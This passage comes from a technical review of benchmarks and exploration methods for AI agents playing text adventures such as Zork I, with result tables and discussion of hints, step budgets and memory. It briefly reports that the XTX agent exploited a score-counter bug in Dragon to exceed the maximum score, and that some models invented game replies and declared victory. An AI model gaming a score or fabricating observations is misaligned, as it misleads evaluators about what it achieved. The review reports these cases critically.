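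World rules are facts such as "you can only cook in the kitchen". Scores were 4 points lower with prompts that included both rules and templates than with templates alone. This is weak evidence that rules lower scores, because 4 points is less than half the value of one game out of ten, and the prompts may also have differed in wording.

Extra information also narrows the gap between models. The strongest models in TALES score 100% on these ten games with the minimal prompt, so extra information can't raise their scores. Qwen3-8B trails them by 82 points without the list and by 61 with it.

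Cui and colleagues then tested whether the same information helps during training. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the four generated worlds, with the list of admissible actions in the prompt, with the output of `help`, or with neither. They report that such information can inflate success rates by up to 60%. The list helped greatly in ALFWorld and TextWorldExpress, but it brought no similar gain in TextWorld and made results worse in ScienceWorld. TextWorld and ScienceWorld both have many actions that can ruin the task, and the list does not distinguish these from harmless ones. ScienceWorld's list can also be long enough to fill the prompt with useless commands. Training there took about 54 hours with the list and 22 without. The output of `help` improved results everywhere except in TextWorldExpress, where it only repeats the objective.

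How much it helps to tell a model a rule depends on how unfamiliar the rule is and whether the model applies it. In *DiG-bench*, where the rules are the main thing to discover, stating them plainly helped Gemini win far more games. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a smaller effect in BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words. Jev played 250 missions twice, once with a prompt that didn't explain what actions do and once with BALROG's instructions added. It completed 24 missions only with the instructions and 12 only without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Even with the instructions, 94% of its forward moves ran into an obstacle, compared with 96% without them. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent will use a fact just because it is in the prompt.

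*Playing With AI* (2026), which reports 40 runs of *Zork I*, uses a basic prompt that contains little more than the game's name and a request for valid commands. The name alone may be enough for a model trained on text about *Zork* to recall parts of the map. The models could also access their earlier chats, so one run may have affected the next.

TextQuests includes the maximum score in the prompt along with the game's name. In the house, an agent that knows the maximum is 10 can stop as soon as it has the coin. Without that number, it would have to consider whether the unopened containers hold something valuable.

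### Hints

Infocom sold hint booklets for its games, and Phan and colleagues ran TextQuests both with and without them. With hints, the agent has the complete booklet in its prompt from the start. The booklet gives increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. For the control panel on the dam in *Zork I*, the player learns that the bolt can be turned, then that turning it requires the wrench, then that the panel must be active before the bolt will turn. The agent still has to find the wrench and work out how to activate the panel.

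The scores below are the average percentage of each game's checkpoints that the agent reached in 500 commands. A checkpoint is a predefined event that the simulator can verify, such as solving an essential puzzle.

| Model | Without hints | With hints | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 37.4 |
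| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 1.1 |

No model finished a game without hints, while GPT-5 finished five of the 25 with them. The gain from hints depends both on how much of the difficulty comes from discovery and on how well a model can find the relevant line in a long hint booklet and apply it to its current position. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini scored within a point of each other without hints, but Grok 3 mini scored 28 points lower when both had the same booklet.

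These results are from 2025, and newer models may benefit more or less. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) shows that hints still help the models of late 2026 with written puzzles. On 40 puzzles that came with hints, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the loss was on puzzles with two or more hints. As a control, both models attempted another 215 puzzles twice with identical prompts. Their accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops. Evaluators of text games can add the same control by repeating some runs with nothing changed.

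Hints can also arrive during play. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of graphical adventure games, describes a test that gave the agent a hint only after a set number of steps without progress. The agent can therefore explore before it gets help, and the number of hints it receives is a rough measure of how often it got stuck. But agents that get stuck more often receive more information, so final scores are not directly comparable across agents.

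### Saved games

Saving and restoring lets the agent obtain facts at less risk, though it doesn't reveal any directly. In the example of the tiger behind one of two doors, the agent should listen first only because opening the wrong door carries a large penalty. If it can save the game, it can open the left door and, if the tiger is there, restore the game and open the right one. It ends with the reward of 10 every time without having to listen.

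With the automatic saves in TextQuests, an agent that dies while experimenting loses only a few commands. Its score doesn't drop either, because Phan and colleagues count the highest progress it reaches in the run. After 500 commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had made over 10% more progress with the saves than without them, and Grok 3 mini 6% more. Phan and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more, though they base this on only three models.

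Whether to allow restoring depends on what the agent will be used for. A programmer can undo a bad edit, so an agent that writes code can reasonably be allowed to restore in a test. A test for an agent that will handle equipment or send messages should block restoring, because the agent can't take back those actions. Cui and colleagues blocked the save, load, restore and undo commands in their 500-command runs.

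### How the agent submits a command

The reply format shouldn't affect what the agent can discover, but it can ruin a run. TALES expects a bare phrase and sends the model's whole response to the game. TextQuests has the model reply in JSON, a structured data format, with one field for reasoning and one for the command.

Several Claude models invented the game's replies when the format was bare text. In the house, such a model might type `open wardrobe`, write that it finds a coin inside, take the coin and declare victory. The game receives all of this as one garbled command, and the agent then revises its beliefs based on observations the game never returned.

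In the runs that Cui and colleagues audited, the failure cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 to 5.3%. The audited games were probably easier than most, since without the failure the model scored more than twice as high on them as its 17.3% average across all of Jericho.

The action tool that fixed the problem has a single field for the command, and Cui and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to use it. They refuse on principle to extract the first command from a longer reply, which they call the kind of custom repair that TALES exists to avoid. They argue that the tool is different because it is a standard interface and leaves the model's output unchanged.

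The best argument for the repair is that the tool contains no information about the game. A model that uses it still has to find the key, and a score of 5.3% would have been a poor measure of how well Claude Opus 4.8 explores. But Cui and colleagues introduced the tool for particular models after seeing them fail, so those models got a second interface while most others had only the first. The failure is also a real weakness, even if not one in exploration, because a user who connects the same model to a plain-text system would encounter it too.

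Claude Opus 4.6 can play without the tool, so Cui and colleagues ran it both ways to check whether the tool gives an advantage. It scored 16.2% on Jericho without the tool and 17.8% with it. The standard deviations across repeated runs were 1.2 and 1.8 points respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. But the difference is larger than the gap between some neighbouring models in the ranking, so the tool could still affect their order.

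The repair is fair in a test of exploration if the evaluator also reports the score without it. Giving every model the same tool would be fairer. The problem may also be temporary, since Claude Opus 5.5 plays normally in bare text.

### The step budget

A step budget limits how many points any player can earn. Following a walkthrough of *Zork I* earns 29% of the points in 100 commands, 77% in 300 and all of them in 400. Across Jericho, following the walkthroughs earns an average of 58% in 100 commands, so a score of 20% at that budget is about a third of that average. The 58% is a lower bound on what is possible, because a walkthrough may not collect points in the fastest order.

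Cui and colleagues limited agents to 100 commands in TALES because that leaves time to make mistakes and recover in the generated worlds, but not enough for an agent acting at random to succeed. They also gave seven models 300 commands to test whether the limit was lowering scores. The extra 200 commands produced gains of up to 16.4% in Jericho but little improvement in the other worlds, where the better models were already near the maximum.

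Longer runs cost more, so it would be useful to know in advance which models will benefit from them. Cui and colleagues looked for signs of this in the first 100 commands, mainly in games outside Jericho, and compared them with each model's later gain in Jericho. A rank correlation of 1 means that the sign ranked the models in the same order as their gains, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Behaviour in the first 100 commands | Rank correlation with later gain |
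|---|---|
| Observations in commands 71 to 100 stay varied compared with those in 1 to 30 | 0.93 |
| The score stalls for at least 15 commands, then rises again | 0.92 |
| The run reaches its best score late | 0.79 |
| The score rises in commands 76 to 100 | 0.75 |
| The agent refers to things that are absent or don't exist | −0.39 |
| The agent repeats failed commands or goes in loops | −0.82 |

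It is plausible that agents still seeing new things near command 100 made good use of more time, while agents going in circles mostly continued to do so, but the evidence is thin. With seven models, a correlation of 0.93 means the two rankings differ by two swaps of neighbours. Each model had only one run per game, and Cui and colleagues tried several measures, which makes it more likely that one would fit well by chance. The models also ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4 nano, so almost any measure of general ability might have predicted the gains. The signs are good enough for deciding which models to run for longer, but not for estimating a score that nobody has measured.

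Phan and colleagues extended some TextQuests runs from 500 to 800 commands and called the extra progress minimal. Without hints, five models gained between 2.2 and 5.2 percentage points. GPT-5 mini gained the most, going from 15.9% to 21.1%, about a third more progress with 60% more commands.

A suitable budget also goes out of date as models improve. OpenAI's o3 scored 13.3% on *Zork I* in 100 commands and only 20.9% in 1,000, so evaluators would have learned little about it from a longer test. The newer GPT-6 Astra scores 24.9% of Jericho's points in 100 commands and 66.9% in 500. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by running the longest budget they can afford and also reporting the score at several earlier points. TALES can also replay a finished run and let the model continue from the last command, so evaluators don't have to pay for the first part again.

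The evaluator must also decide whether to tell the agent its command limit. The value of opening a drawer depends on how many commands remain to use what is inside, so an agent that doesn't know the limit can't weigh exploration against exploitation properly. The prompt in the 500-command TALES runs didn't state the limit. One advantage of leaving it out is that the score after the first 100 commands is a fair estimate of the score in a 100-command test. An agent that knew it had 500 commands might reasonably spend the first 100 drawing a map.

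### What to report

Publishing the prompt is necessary but may not be enough to show what the agent was told. The TextWorld prompt in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) includes an instruction to prefer commands from a list of admissible actions that "may be provided". This wording would fit a test with or without the list.

Evaluators who keep a prompt private can still disclose what kinds of help it contains. For example, the blog Entropic Thoughts describes a text-adventure test that includes questions in each turn about the agent's goals and unsolved puzzles, because most models otherwise fixate on some insignificant part of the game. Its writer withholds the exact wording, arguing that private tests are a good counterweight to impressive public benchmark results.

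| Condition | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, or every kind of information in it, including the game's name and maximum score |
| Admissible actions | Whether the agent saw a list, and whether it had to choose from it |
| Templates and rules | Which ones the agent was given, and whether `help` would have revealed them |
| Hints and printed extras | Which ones, and whether they came at the start or after a delay |
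| Saved games | Whether the agent could save, restore, undo or restart |
| Submission | Bare text, a fixed format or a tool; what happened to malformed replies; any differences between models |
| Step budget | The number of commands, whether the agent knew it, and whether rejected commands and restores counted |
| Memory | How much of the history the agent kept, and whether anything carried over from earlier runs |
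| Model settings | The exact model version, temperature and amount of reasoning allowed |
| Runs | The games and versions, the random seeds, and the number of runs per game |

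## Getting an agent to explore

The conditions of a test determine what an agent can discover, but the agent still has to explore to discover it. Rewards are too sparse to guide it at first, and random play rarely finds any. If the agent picks randomly among four directions at each move, it will follow a specific ten-move path about once in a million tries (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found several ways around this for reinforcement-learning agents. Language models have since overtaken those agents, but many methods for language models reuse the same ideas.

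### Coin Collector

*Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté et al., 2018) introduced Coin Collector, a family of games designed to isolate the problem of exploration. The player starts at one end of a chain of rooms, and the only reward is a coin at the other end. The parser accepts five commands, which are `take coin` and `go` with each of the four directions. The agent chooses the verb and the object separately, so it can also produce five useless pairs such as `take north`.

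Easy games have no side rooms. In medium games, each room on the path has one dead-end side room, and in hard games it has two, so every exit leads to another room. A game's level is the length of its shortest solution.

A random player can also reach the coin by wandering back and forth, so its chances are better than one in a million. But in a level 10 hard game this would take several hundred moves on average, and most training runs stopped after 50.

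### Paying for new observations

One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for seeing something new. Yuan and colleagues tried two versions, both based on n(o), the number of times the agent has seen the text o.

The cumulative bonus is β · n(o)^(−1/3), where β sets the bonus's size and n(o) is the number of times the agent has seen the text o since training began. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 at the first sighting, 0.5 at the eighth and 0.1 at the thousandth. The episodic bonus is β the first time the agent sees a text in an episode, which is one play of the game from the start, and 0 for the rest of that episode.

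Suppose an agent in the house with the locked chest takes the same short walk in every episode. It starts in the hall, so when it returns there, it has already seen the room once.

| Command | Room | Cumulative bonus, episode 1 | Cumulative bonus, episode 8 | Episodic bonus, any episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `go north` | kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| `go south` | hall | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0 |
| `go east` | bedroom | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

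If the agent goes down to the cellar for the first time in episode 8, the cumulative bonus is 1, twice what it gets for the kitchen. This steers the agent towards whatever it has visited least in training. But the bonus depends on visits in earlier episodes, which give the agent no information about a different house, and it fades as training goes on.

In every episode of every game, the episodic bonus rewards the agent for going somewhere it has not yet been in that run. To earn it, the agent needs some way of avoiding places it has already visited. That habit is useful in an unfamiliar house, so there is good reason to expect the episodic version to generalise better. It also trains the agent to explore within a single run, as a first-time player must.

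Yuan and colleagues trained two kinds of network. One saw only the current text and its own previous command, while the other also carried a memory from step to step. Without a bonus, neither learned to solve even simple games. The cumulative bonus helped somewhat, but less as the games got harder, while the episodic bonus remained very helpful.

The team then trained agents with the episodic bonus on up to 500 games of level 10 and tested them on new games of levels 5 to 30. During the test they switched off the bonus and all learning, so the agents relied on what they had learned in training. On easy games, both networks solved level 30 almost perfectly. On hard games, both started to overfit the training games, so the team kept the version of each agent that did best on ten separate games. The network without a memory then performed almost perfectly.

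This was surprising, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the agent's commands. Except when backing out of dead ends, it always tried the exits in anticlockwise order, which requires knowing only the previous command. The strategy works in every hard game because the maps have no loops. In a house where the rooms form a ring, the agent could go round forever. The experiment therefore shows that an episodic bonus can teach systematic search, but even the best result isn't evidence that the agent learned to remember where it had been. An evaluator who wants to test memory with this kind of game should generate maps with loops.

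Counting exact texts also works only in small games. If a game varies its wording at random, rooms the agent has already visited count as new. An agent can even make the kitchen count as new by dropping a lamp there, since the room's description now mentions the lamp. Osborne and colleagues object more broadly that an agent rewarded this way only searches for unseen states and doesn't use what it could understand about its surroundings.

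### Returning before exploring

A bonus doesn't solve the problem of getting back. An agent that happens to reach a distant room in one episode has to find its way there again in the next before it can explore any further. Go-Explore, a method first developed for video games, stores the places the agent has reached and starts from them. Madotto, Namazifar and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games*, adapted it to text in two phases. The first phase explores:

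1. The program converts the room description into a list of numbers that reflects the meanings of its words, and adds the current score. It rounds the result so that similar situations share one entry, called a cell.
2. It stores each new cell in an archive, together with the commands that led there.
3. It selects a promising cell, using information such as the score, and gets back to it by repeating the stored commands.
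4. From there it plays at random, choosing from the admissible actions.
5. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer commands, it replaces the stored route.

In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate the best routes.

The ten-move path shows why returning helps so much. If the agent always resumes from the furthest room it has found, each new room takes four random tries on average, so the whole path takes about 40 tries instead of a million. Including the moves needed to get back each time, the total is about 220 commands. A real agent needs more, because it doesn't know which of its stored rooms lies on the path.

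Madotto and colleagues tested the first phase on ten hard Coin Collector games of level 30. It found the shortest solution, 30 commands long, after about 205,000 commands, including those used to return to cells. The two networks with the episodic bonus needed 547,000 and 509,000 commands, and their solutions were about 39 and 42 commands long. The first phase also found a winning route in 4,279 of the 4,440 generated cooking games in CookingWorld.

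Success depends heavily on what counts as the same cell. Madotto and colleagues used only the room description and the score. In the house, the hall looks the same whether or not the player is carrying the lamp, and the score is zero in both cases, so the archive would keep the shorter route, the one without the lamp. To get any further, the agent would have to carry the lamp from the bedroom to the cellar and light it in a single burst of random play. CookingWorld games are worth about 4.5 points each on average, so their scores separate many situations that look alike.

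The second phase is less impressive as exploration. The imitating network won 207 of 444 unseen cooking games without a list of admissible actions, while the best comparison agent won 37 with such a list. But the network learned from the shortest winning routes found in the first phase, which had few or no wrong turns and so gave it little training in what to do after opening an empty cupboard. This may partly explain why most of its losses were in the hardest games, although Madotto and colleagues mainly blame the network's inability to tell similar rooms apart.

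### Noticing that the agent is stuck

In *Zork I*, the player enters a dark cellar where a monster called a grue eats anyone without a light. The lamp is in the house above, and picking it up earns no points. Reinforcement-learning agents learned to reach the cellar, which does earn points, but kept dying there.

Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues (2020), in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue*, call such a place a bottleneck. They graph a game's dependencies, with each item, location or reward pointing to whatever requires it, and arrange the graph in levels so that nothing depends on anything else on its own level. A bottleneck is a state that is alone on its level and has a reward somewhere beyond it. In the house, the player can fetch the lamp and the key in either order, so they share a level. The lit cellar is alone on the next level, with the coin beyond it, so it is a bottleneck.

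An agent can't see this graph, so it has to infer from its own progress that it is stuck. A stalled score is unreliable evidence of this, because an agent that is exploring well may also go a long time without points. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore extended Q\*BERT, an agent that keeps a knowledge graph (a set of linked facts about the world) and fills it in by asking a language model fixed questions, such as "What am I carrying?". The extended agent, MC!Q\*BERT, gets a bonus for each fact that has never been in its knowledge graph, in any episode. If neither its score nor this bonus improves for a set number of steps, called its patience, it concludes that it is stuck.

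The agent then works backwards through the states on its best route so far, restarting from each one and training a new policy (a rule for choosing commands) for a fixed number of steps. If the new policy beats the previous best, the agent adds it to a chain of policies and continues from there. If no restart helps, training ends. In the grue example, the agent backs up to a point before the cellar and learns to take the lamp.

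On *Zork I*, Q\*BERT reached at most 35 of 350 points and MC!Q\*BERT reached 41.6, averaged over five training runs. MC!Q\*BERT was the first learning agent to get past the grue. Without the bonus for new facts, an agent with the same backtracking reached only 32, because it settled on a quick route to the cellar and never learned to take the lamp. A version of Go-Explore reached 31. MC!Q\*BERT had the best score, or tied for it, in eight of nine games.

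The gains are small for such an elaborate method. To stop the bonus from overwhelming the game's own reward, Ammanabrolu and colleagues multiply it by (r + ε)/r_max, where r is the game reward, r_max is the maximum score and ε is a small constant. But this makes the bonus smallest when the score gives the agent no guidance. In the house, the factor would be ε/10 for the first ten commands.

### Exploiting first, then exploring

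*Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, XTX, that can return to promising places without saved states. XTX divides each episode into two stages. In the first, it follows a policy trained to imitate a selection of its own past runs. The selection favours high scores and, among runs with equal scores, shorter ones. XTX switches to the second stage once it matches the best score in the selection or has used as many commands as the longest selected run. It then explores with a different policy for up to about 50 commands.

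The exploring policy gets a bonus for commands whose effects are still unfamiliar. A network predicts each command from the text before and after it. A large error suggests that the agent has rarely tried the command in such a situation, so the bonus grows with the error.

XTX also explores a little in the first stage. At each step, it uses the exploring policy with probability 1/(2T), where T is the maximum episode length, so it takes at most one such step every two episodes on average. When Tuyls and colleagues removed this exploration, the agent got completely stuck in *Zork I*.

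The full XTX method averaged 103.4 points in *Zork I*. An agent that used the exploring policy throughout averaged 44.1, although its best episode reached 105, so it could find good routes but not repeat them. An agent that returned as XTX does and then acted at random, much like Go-Explore, averaged 34.1. When the game included random events, XTX still averaged 67.7.

Across 12 Jericho games, XTX averaged 56.3% of the maximum score. The version with random exploration averaged 49.2%, and the single-policy agents averaged about 30%. *Dragon* inflates these figures. XTX exploited a bug in that game's score counter to get 96.7 points out of a possible 25, and the published average matches a calculation that counts this as 100%. Without *Dragon*, XTX averages about 52%, and its lead over DRRN, an older single-policy agent, falls from 27 percentage points to 19.

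XTX also had more help than MC!Q\*BERT, which composed its own commands from templates. XTX chose from Jericho's list of admissible actions, and in eight of the games Tuyls and colleagues added walkthrough actions that were missing from the list. The list alone helps a lot, since DRRN used it to reach 55 points in its best *Zork I* episodes, more than MC!Q\*BERT's 41.6, without any special method of exploring.

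### Handing the choices to a language model

All these agents had to learn from rewards that a lamp is useful in the dark. Language models have learned this before they start playing, so they have much less need for such methods. GPT-6 Astra earned two-thirds of Jericho's points without thousands of practice episodes on each game. The comparison with XTX is loose because the games and budgets differ, but XTX also had the help of a list of commands that worked.

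Even with common sense, a language model can miss a room or give up on a puzzle too early. Intelligent Go-Explore keeps the archive of the original method and uses a language model to decide which stored state to return to, what to try there, and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. From a description of a locked chest, the model can identify the place as important even though the score is still zero. If the stored text includes what the player is carrying, the model can also identify why being in the hall with the lamp is different from being there without it.

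Researchers can also train a language model with a reward for coverage, the share of an environment's discoverable facts that it uncovers.

### Learning between attempts

Some methods let a language model improve over repeated attempts at a game without further training. The simplest is to put transcripts of earlier attempts in the prompt. *Reflexion* instead has the model write notes on its mistakes.

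Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, change the model's choices more directly. Their method, JitRL, works as follows:

1. After each attempt, a language model rates every command by how much it helped. The program adds up the ratings from each command to the end of the attempt, counting later ones for less, and stores the total with the command and a summary of the situation.
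2. In the next attempt, the program looks up the most similar stored situations at every step.
3. It calculates an advantage for each possible command, which is the average total for that command minus the average for all commands in those situations.
4. It raises the probability of commands with a positive advantage and lowers the others.

The new probability of a command is proportional to p · exp(βA), where p is the model's original probability, A is the advantage (scaled so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1), and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that in the hall the model gives `go north` a probability of 0.7 and `go east` 0.3. Past attempts that went north had totals of 0 and 2, and those that went east had 6 and 8. The overall average is 4, so the advantages are −3 and +3, which scale to −1 and +1. With β = 1, the probability of going east rises from 0.3 to 0.76.

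This rule alone would only reinforce what the agent has already done, so JitRL sometimes assumes that a command with no record has a value slightly above the average. The extra amount shrinks as records of similar situations accumulate, much as the cumulative count bonus does. The rest of the time, JitRL gives the untried command a value of zero. Where past attempts went well, zero is below average, which discourages the agent from trying anything new.

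Li and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50 attempts at each of three Jericho games. In *Zork I*, the model averaged 8.5 points without learning, 22.9 with transcripts of earlier attempts in its prompt, 26.1 with *Reflexion* and 53.0 with JitRL. JitRL scored 69 on its last attempt. The best competing method, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt and settings between attempts, averaged 46.8.

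Some of the exploration comes from outside the learning rule. The prompt tells the model to explore every new location thoroughly before leaving it, and the model may choose only from the game's list of valid actions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that JitRL also can't reward a command the model never proposes.

### When past success gets in the way

An agent that learns from its successes may keep repeating them. If it earns points in every attempt by opening the first door, its memory will favour doing that again, even if it never gets any further. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EARN, a method that gives less credit for progress the agent has already made several times.

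EARN keeps a record called the progress frontier. In simplified form, this is the highest score the agent has reached in at least two of its last five attempts, and it never goes down. If those attempts scored 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12, the frontier is 12. Commands that lead to a score above 12 get full credit, and commands that only repeat earlier progress get less. The single 15 doesn't raise the frontier, so the agent still has a strong incentive to reach it again.

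After every five attempts, EARN takes the best one and also credits the commands leading up to each gain. For new progress, the credit rises in equal steps to 1 for the command that scored. If four commands led to the gain, they get 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. In the house, this would reward fetching the lamp and the key, which earn no points themselves. It would also reward opening an empty drawer along the way, because the credit depends only on a command's position. EARN supplements these credits with a second set, which it calculates after every attempt.

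In the last four attempts, EARN replays its best stored route command by command instead of exploring, as long as the situation matches the record. If the situation stops matching, EARN returns to the language model.

Sun and colleagues compared EARN with JitRL and four other methods, all using the same open model, Gemma 4 31B. They tested each method on five Jericho games with three budgets (30 attempts of 30 commands each, 50 of 50, and 70 of 70) and averaged the scores of the last four attempts. EARN had the best score in 14 of the 15 combinations of game and budget. In *Zork I* it scored 47.5, 54.0 and 59.0 at the three budgets, while JitRL scored 42.3, 47.5 and 41.0.

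This measure favours EARN because EARN replays its best route in the last four attempts. In those attempts, replay replaced 79% to 86% of the model calls that would have proposed commands. A high score there shows that the agent found a good route and can repeat it, but not that it explored well. An experiment on two games helps to separate repeating a route from exploring well.

| Version, 30 attempts of 30 commands | *ZTUU* | *Zork III* |
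|---|---|---|
| JitRL | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| EARN without replay | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| EARN without credit from the best attempts | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| EARN without credit after every attempt | 16.5 | 5.0 |
| EARN | 20.8 | 4.0 |

EARN outscores JitRL even without replay, so the way it assigns credit probably helps the agent find better routes. But the results cover only two games, and removing one part of the method improved the result in *Zork III*.

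The ScienceWorld results are a better test of exploration, because the objects and materials changed between attempts and a stored route might no longer work. In the task with a material of unknown conductivity, EARN scored 82.0 after 10 attempts and JitRL scored 60.0. After 30 attempts, EARN's lead had shrunk to half a point, 60.5 to 60.0.

The short attempts also limit what the Jericho results can show. Even a player with a walkthrough would be far from finishing *Zork I* after 30 to 70 commands. Such short attempts test how efficiently an agent learns the opening of a game, and leave out most of the links between actions and their much later effects.

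### Small networks as scouts

Trying commands at random with a language model takes a lot of computation, because each command requires a calculation with billions of parameters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, explore with much smaller networks instead, which they call scouts. A scout has roughly 10,000 parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. It learns a game by conventional reinforcement learning and then records its best play. A program converts the recordings into text, and the language model trains on them before practising in the game. Unlike JitRL and EARN, this method changes the language model's weights.

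The team tested the method, SCOUT, on six kinds of puzzle and game, including Sudoku, a small Rubik's Cube and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 before training, 0.38 after reinforcement learning alone and 0.86 with SCOUT. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.60 without training. On the hardest version of the cube, SCOUT used 9.6 hours of GPU time, compared with 24 for direct reinforcement learning.

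The language model can outperform the scout it learns from. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped training a Sudoku scout a tenth of the way through, when it solved 55% of puzzles. The language model solved 42% after studying the scout's recordings and 98% after practising.

None of these games is a text adventure, and the method would be hard to transfer to one. In the main experiments, a scout sees the whole board as symbols and chooses from a short, fixed set of moves. In *Zork*, it would see one room at a time, described in prose, and choose from millions of possible commands. It would also need some of the common sense that makes language models good at such games. A scout might still help with a self-contained puzzle inside a text game, such as a maze or a combination lock.

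### What the methods require

Most of these methods depend on help that an agent may not have outside a simulator.

| Method | Restarts or saved states | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonuses | many restarts in training, none in the test | ten fixed word pairs |
| Go-Explore for text games | return to stored states, in a game without chance events | admissible actions while exploring, none in the test |
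| MC!Q\*BERT | return to stored states, in a game without significant chance events | the game's templates and vocabulary |
| XTX | many restarts, but no saved states | admissible actions, with additions from walkthroughs |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | return to stored states | templates and rules in the prompt |
| JitRL | repeated attempts at the same game | admissible actions |
| EARN | repeated attempts; replay needs matching situations | checks that stored commands are available |
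| SCOUT | many restarts in training | a small, fixed set of moves |

Restarts, like saved games, are realistic only for some uses, although an agent that can't repeat a conversation with a customer could still learn from earlier ones. A list of admissible actions is harder to justify in a real setting. Some agents, such as XTX and Q\*BERT, also receive the output of `look` and `inventory` at every step without using a turn. Osborne and colleagues point out that requesting this information could be costly or risky in the real world.

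Ammanabrolu and colleagues recommend comparing agents only with others that make the same assumptions about the game. For language agents, those assumptions include how many earlier attempts at the game the agent has had.

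## Keeping track of what the agent has seen

Exploring helps an agent only if it remembers what it found. In a realistic game it can't keep a full belief state, so it has to rely on its memory instead. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's external memory as a workable approximation of the belief state. Memory designs differ in which facts they drop and in how easily the agent can use the ones they keep.

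### Ten commands in the house

Suppose the key is in the wardrobe and an agent plays the house like this:

| | Command | What the game prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `go east` | Bedroom. There is a wardrobe here. A lamp is on the bed. |
| 2 | `take lamp` | Taken. |
| 3 | `go west` | Hall. A desk with a drawer stands against the wall. |
| 4 | `open drawer` | The drawer is empty. |
| 5 | `go north` | Kitchen. There is a cupboard here. Stairs lead down. |
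| 6 | `turn on lamp` | The lamp is on. |
| 7 | `go down` | Cellar. There is a chest here. |
| 8 | `open chest` | The chest is locked. |
| 9 | `go up` | Kitchen. There is a cupboard here. Stairs lead down. |
| 10 | `open cupboard` | The cupboard is empty. |

To choose well, the agent has to remember that the chest is locked and that two of the three other containers, including the drawer, were empty. It also has to remember the unopened wardrobe in the bedroom, which must hold the key if any of the three does.

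| Memory | What it might hold now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | all ten commands and replies | a statement of how things stand now |
| Hidden vector | a fixed number of values that depend on all ten replies | anything a person can read |
| Knowledge graph | kitchen → down → cellar; chest → is → locked; you → have → lamp | the key, which the agent has not seen |
| Written summary | "In the kitchen with a lit lamp. Chest in cellar is locked. Drawer and cupboard are empty." | the wardrobe, which this summary happens to omit |
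| Store of uncertain beliefs | key in wardrobe: likely; key in drawer or cupboard: unlikely | any possibility that the agent never considered |

### The full transcript

Most language agents keep the full transcript of the game. *Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) defines an agent's memory in its household game as the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. This loses nothing, but the transcript takes more compute to process as it grows.

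If each turn adds 200 tokens (words or parts of words), the prompt is 100,000 tokens long after 500 commands, and the model has received about 25 million tokens across all turns. Caching, which lets the model reuse earlier computation, makes this practical, but *PABU* (2026) argues that the irrelevant material in a transcript often leads to redundant actions.

TextQuests shows that models can lose track of what they have seen even when the prompt contains the entire history of the game, including their own earlier reasoning. As the prompt grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, Phan and colleagues saw models "remember" picking up items they had never taken, walk in loops, and increasingly repeat old commands instead of forming new plans. In *Zork I*, models recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had actually dropped it in the Atlantis Room.

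In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down. They only had to reverse their route, and the directions were all in the prompt. For example, a player who went up, west and up would return by going down, east and down.

The matchbook error is a clear memory failure, because the model needed one fact and produced a false one. An evaluator can catch such errors automatically by comparing the agent's statements with the game's object tree. The cliff failure is harder to interpret, because a model might recall every step of the climb and still fail to reverse them, which would be a failure of spatial reasoning. Phan and colleagues attribute it to difficulty in building and using a mental map. They give no error rates for either case, and the models date from 2025, so the examples are more useful for recognizing these failures than for estimating how often they happen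 today.

### Hidden vectors

Before language models, agents often used a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers called a hidden vector. At each step, the network combines this vector with the new observation to produce the next one. The vector stays the same size however long the game lasts, so new information may displace old. Which information remains depends on what was useful in training, and an evaluator can't read the vector to check whether it still records, for example, that a drawer was empty.

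A single vector may also blend mutually exclusive possibilities, such as the key being in the drawer and the key being in the wardrobe. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a language model one shared vector for established facts and several others for competing possibilities, each with a weight. After every command, the program checks how well each possibility predicted the result and revises the vectors and their weights accordingly. There is no guarantee that each competing vector will correspond to a single clear possibility.

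| Model and memory | ALFWorld, within 30 commands | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, transcript, no special training | 24.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, transcript, trained on the tasks | 62.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with LAMB, trained on the tasks | 92.5% | 83.5% |
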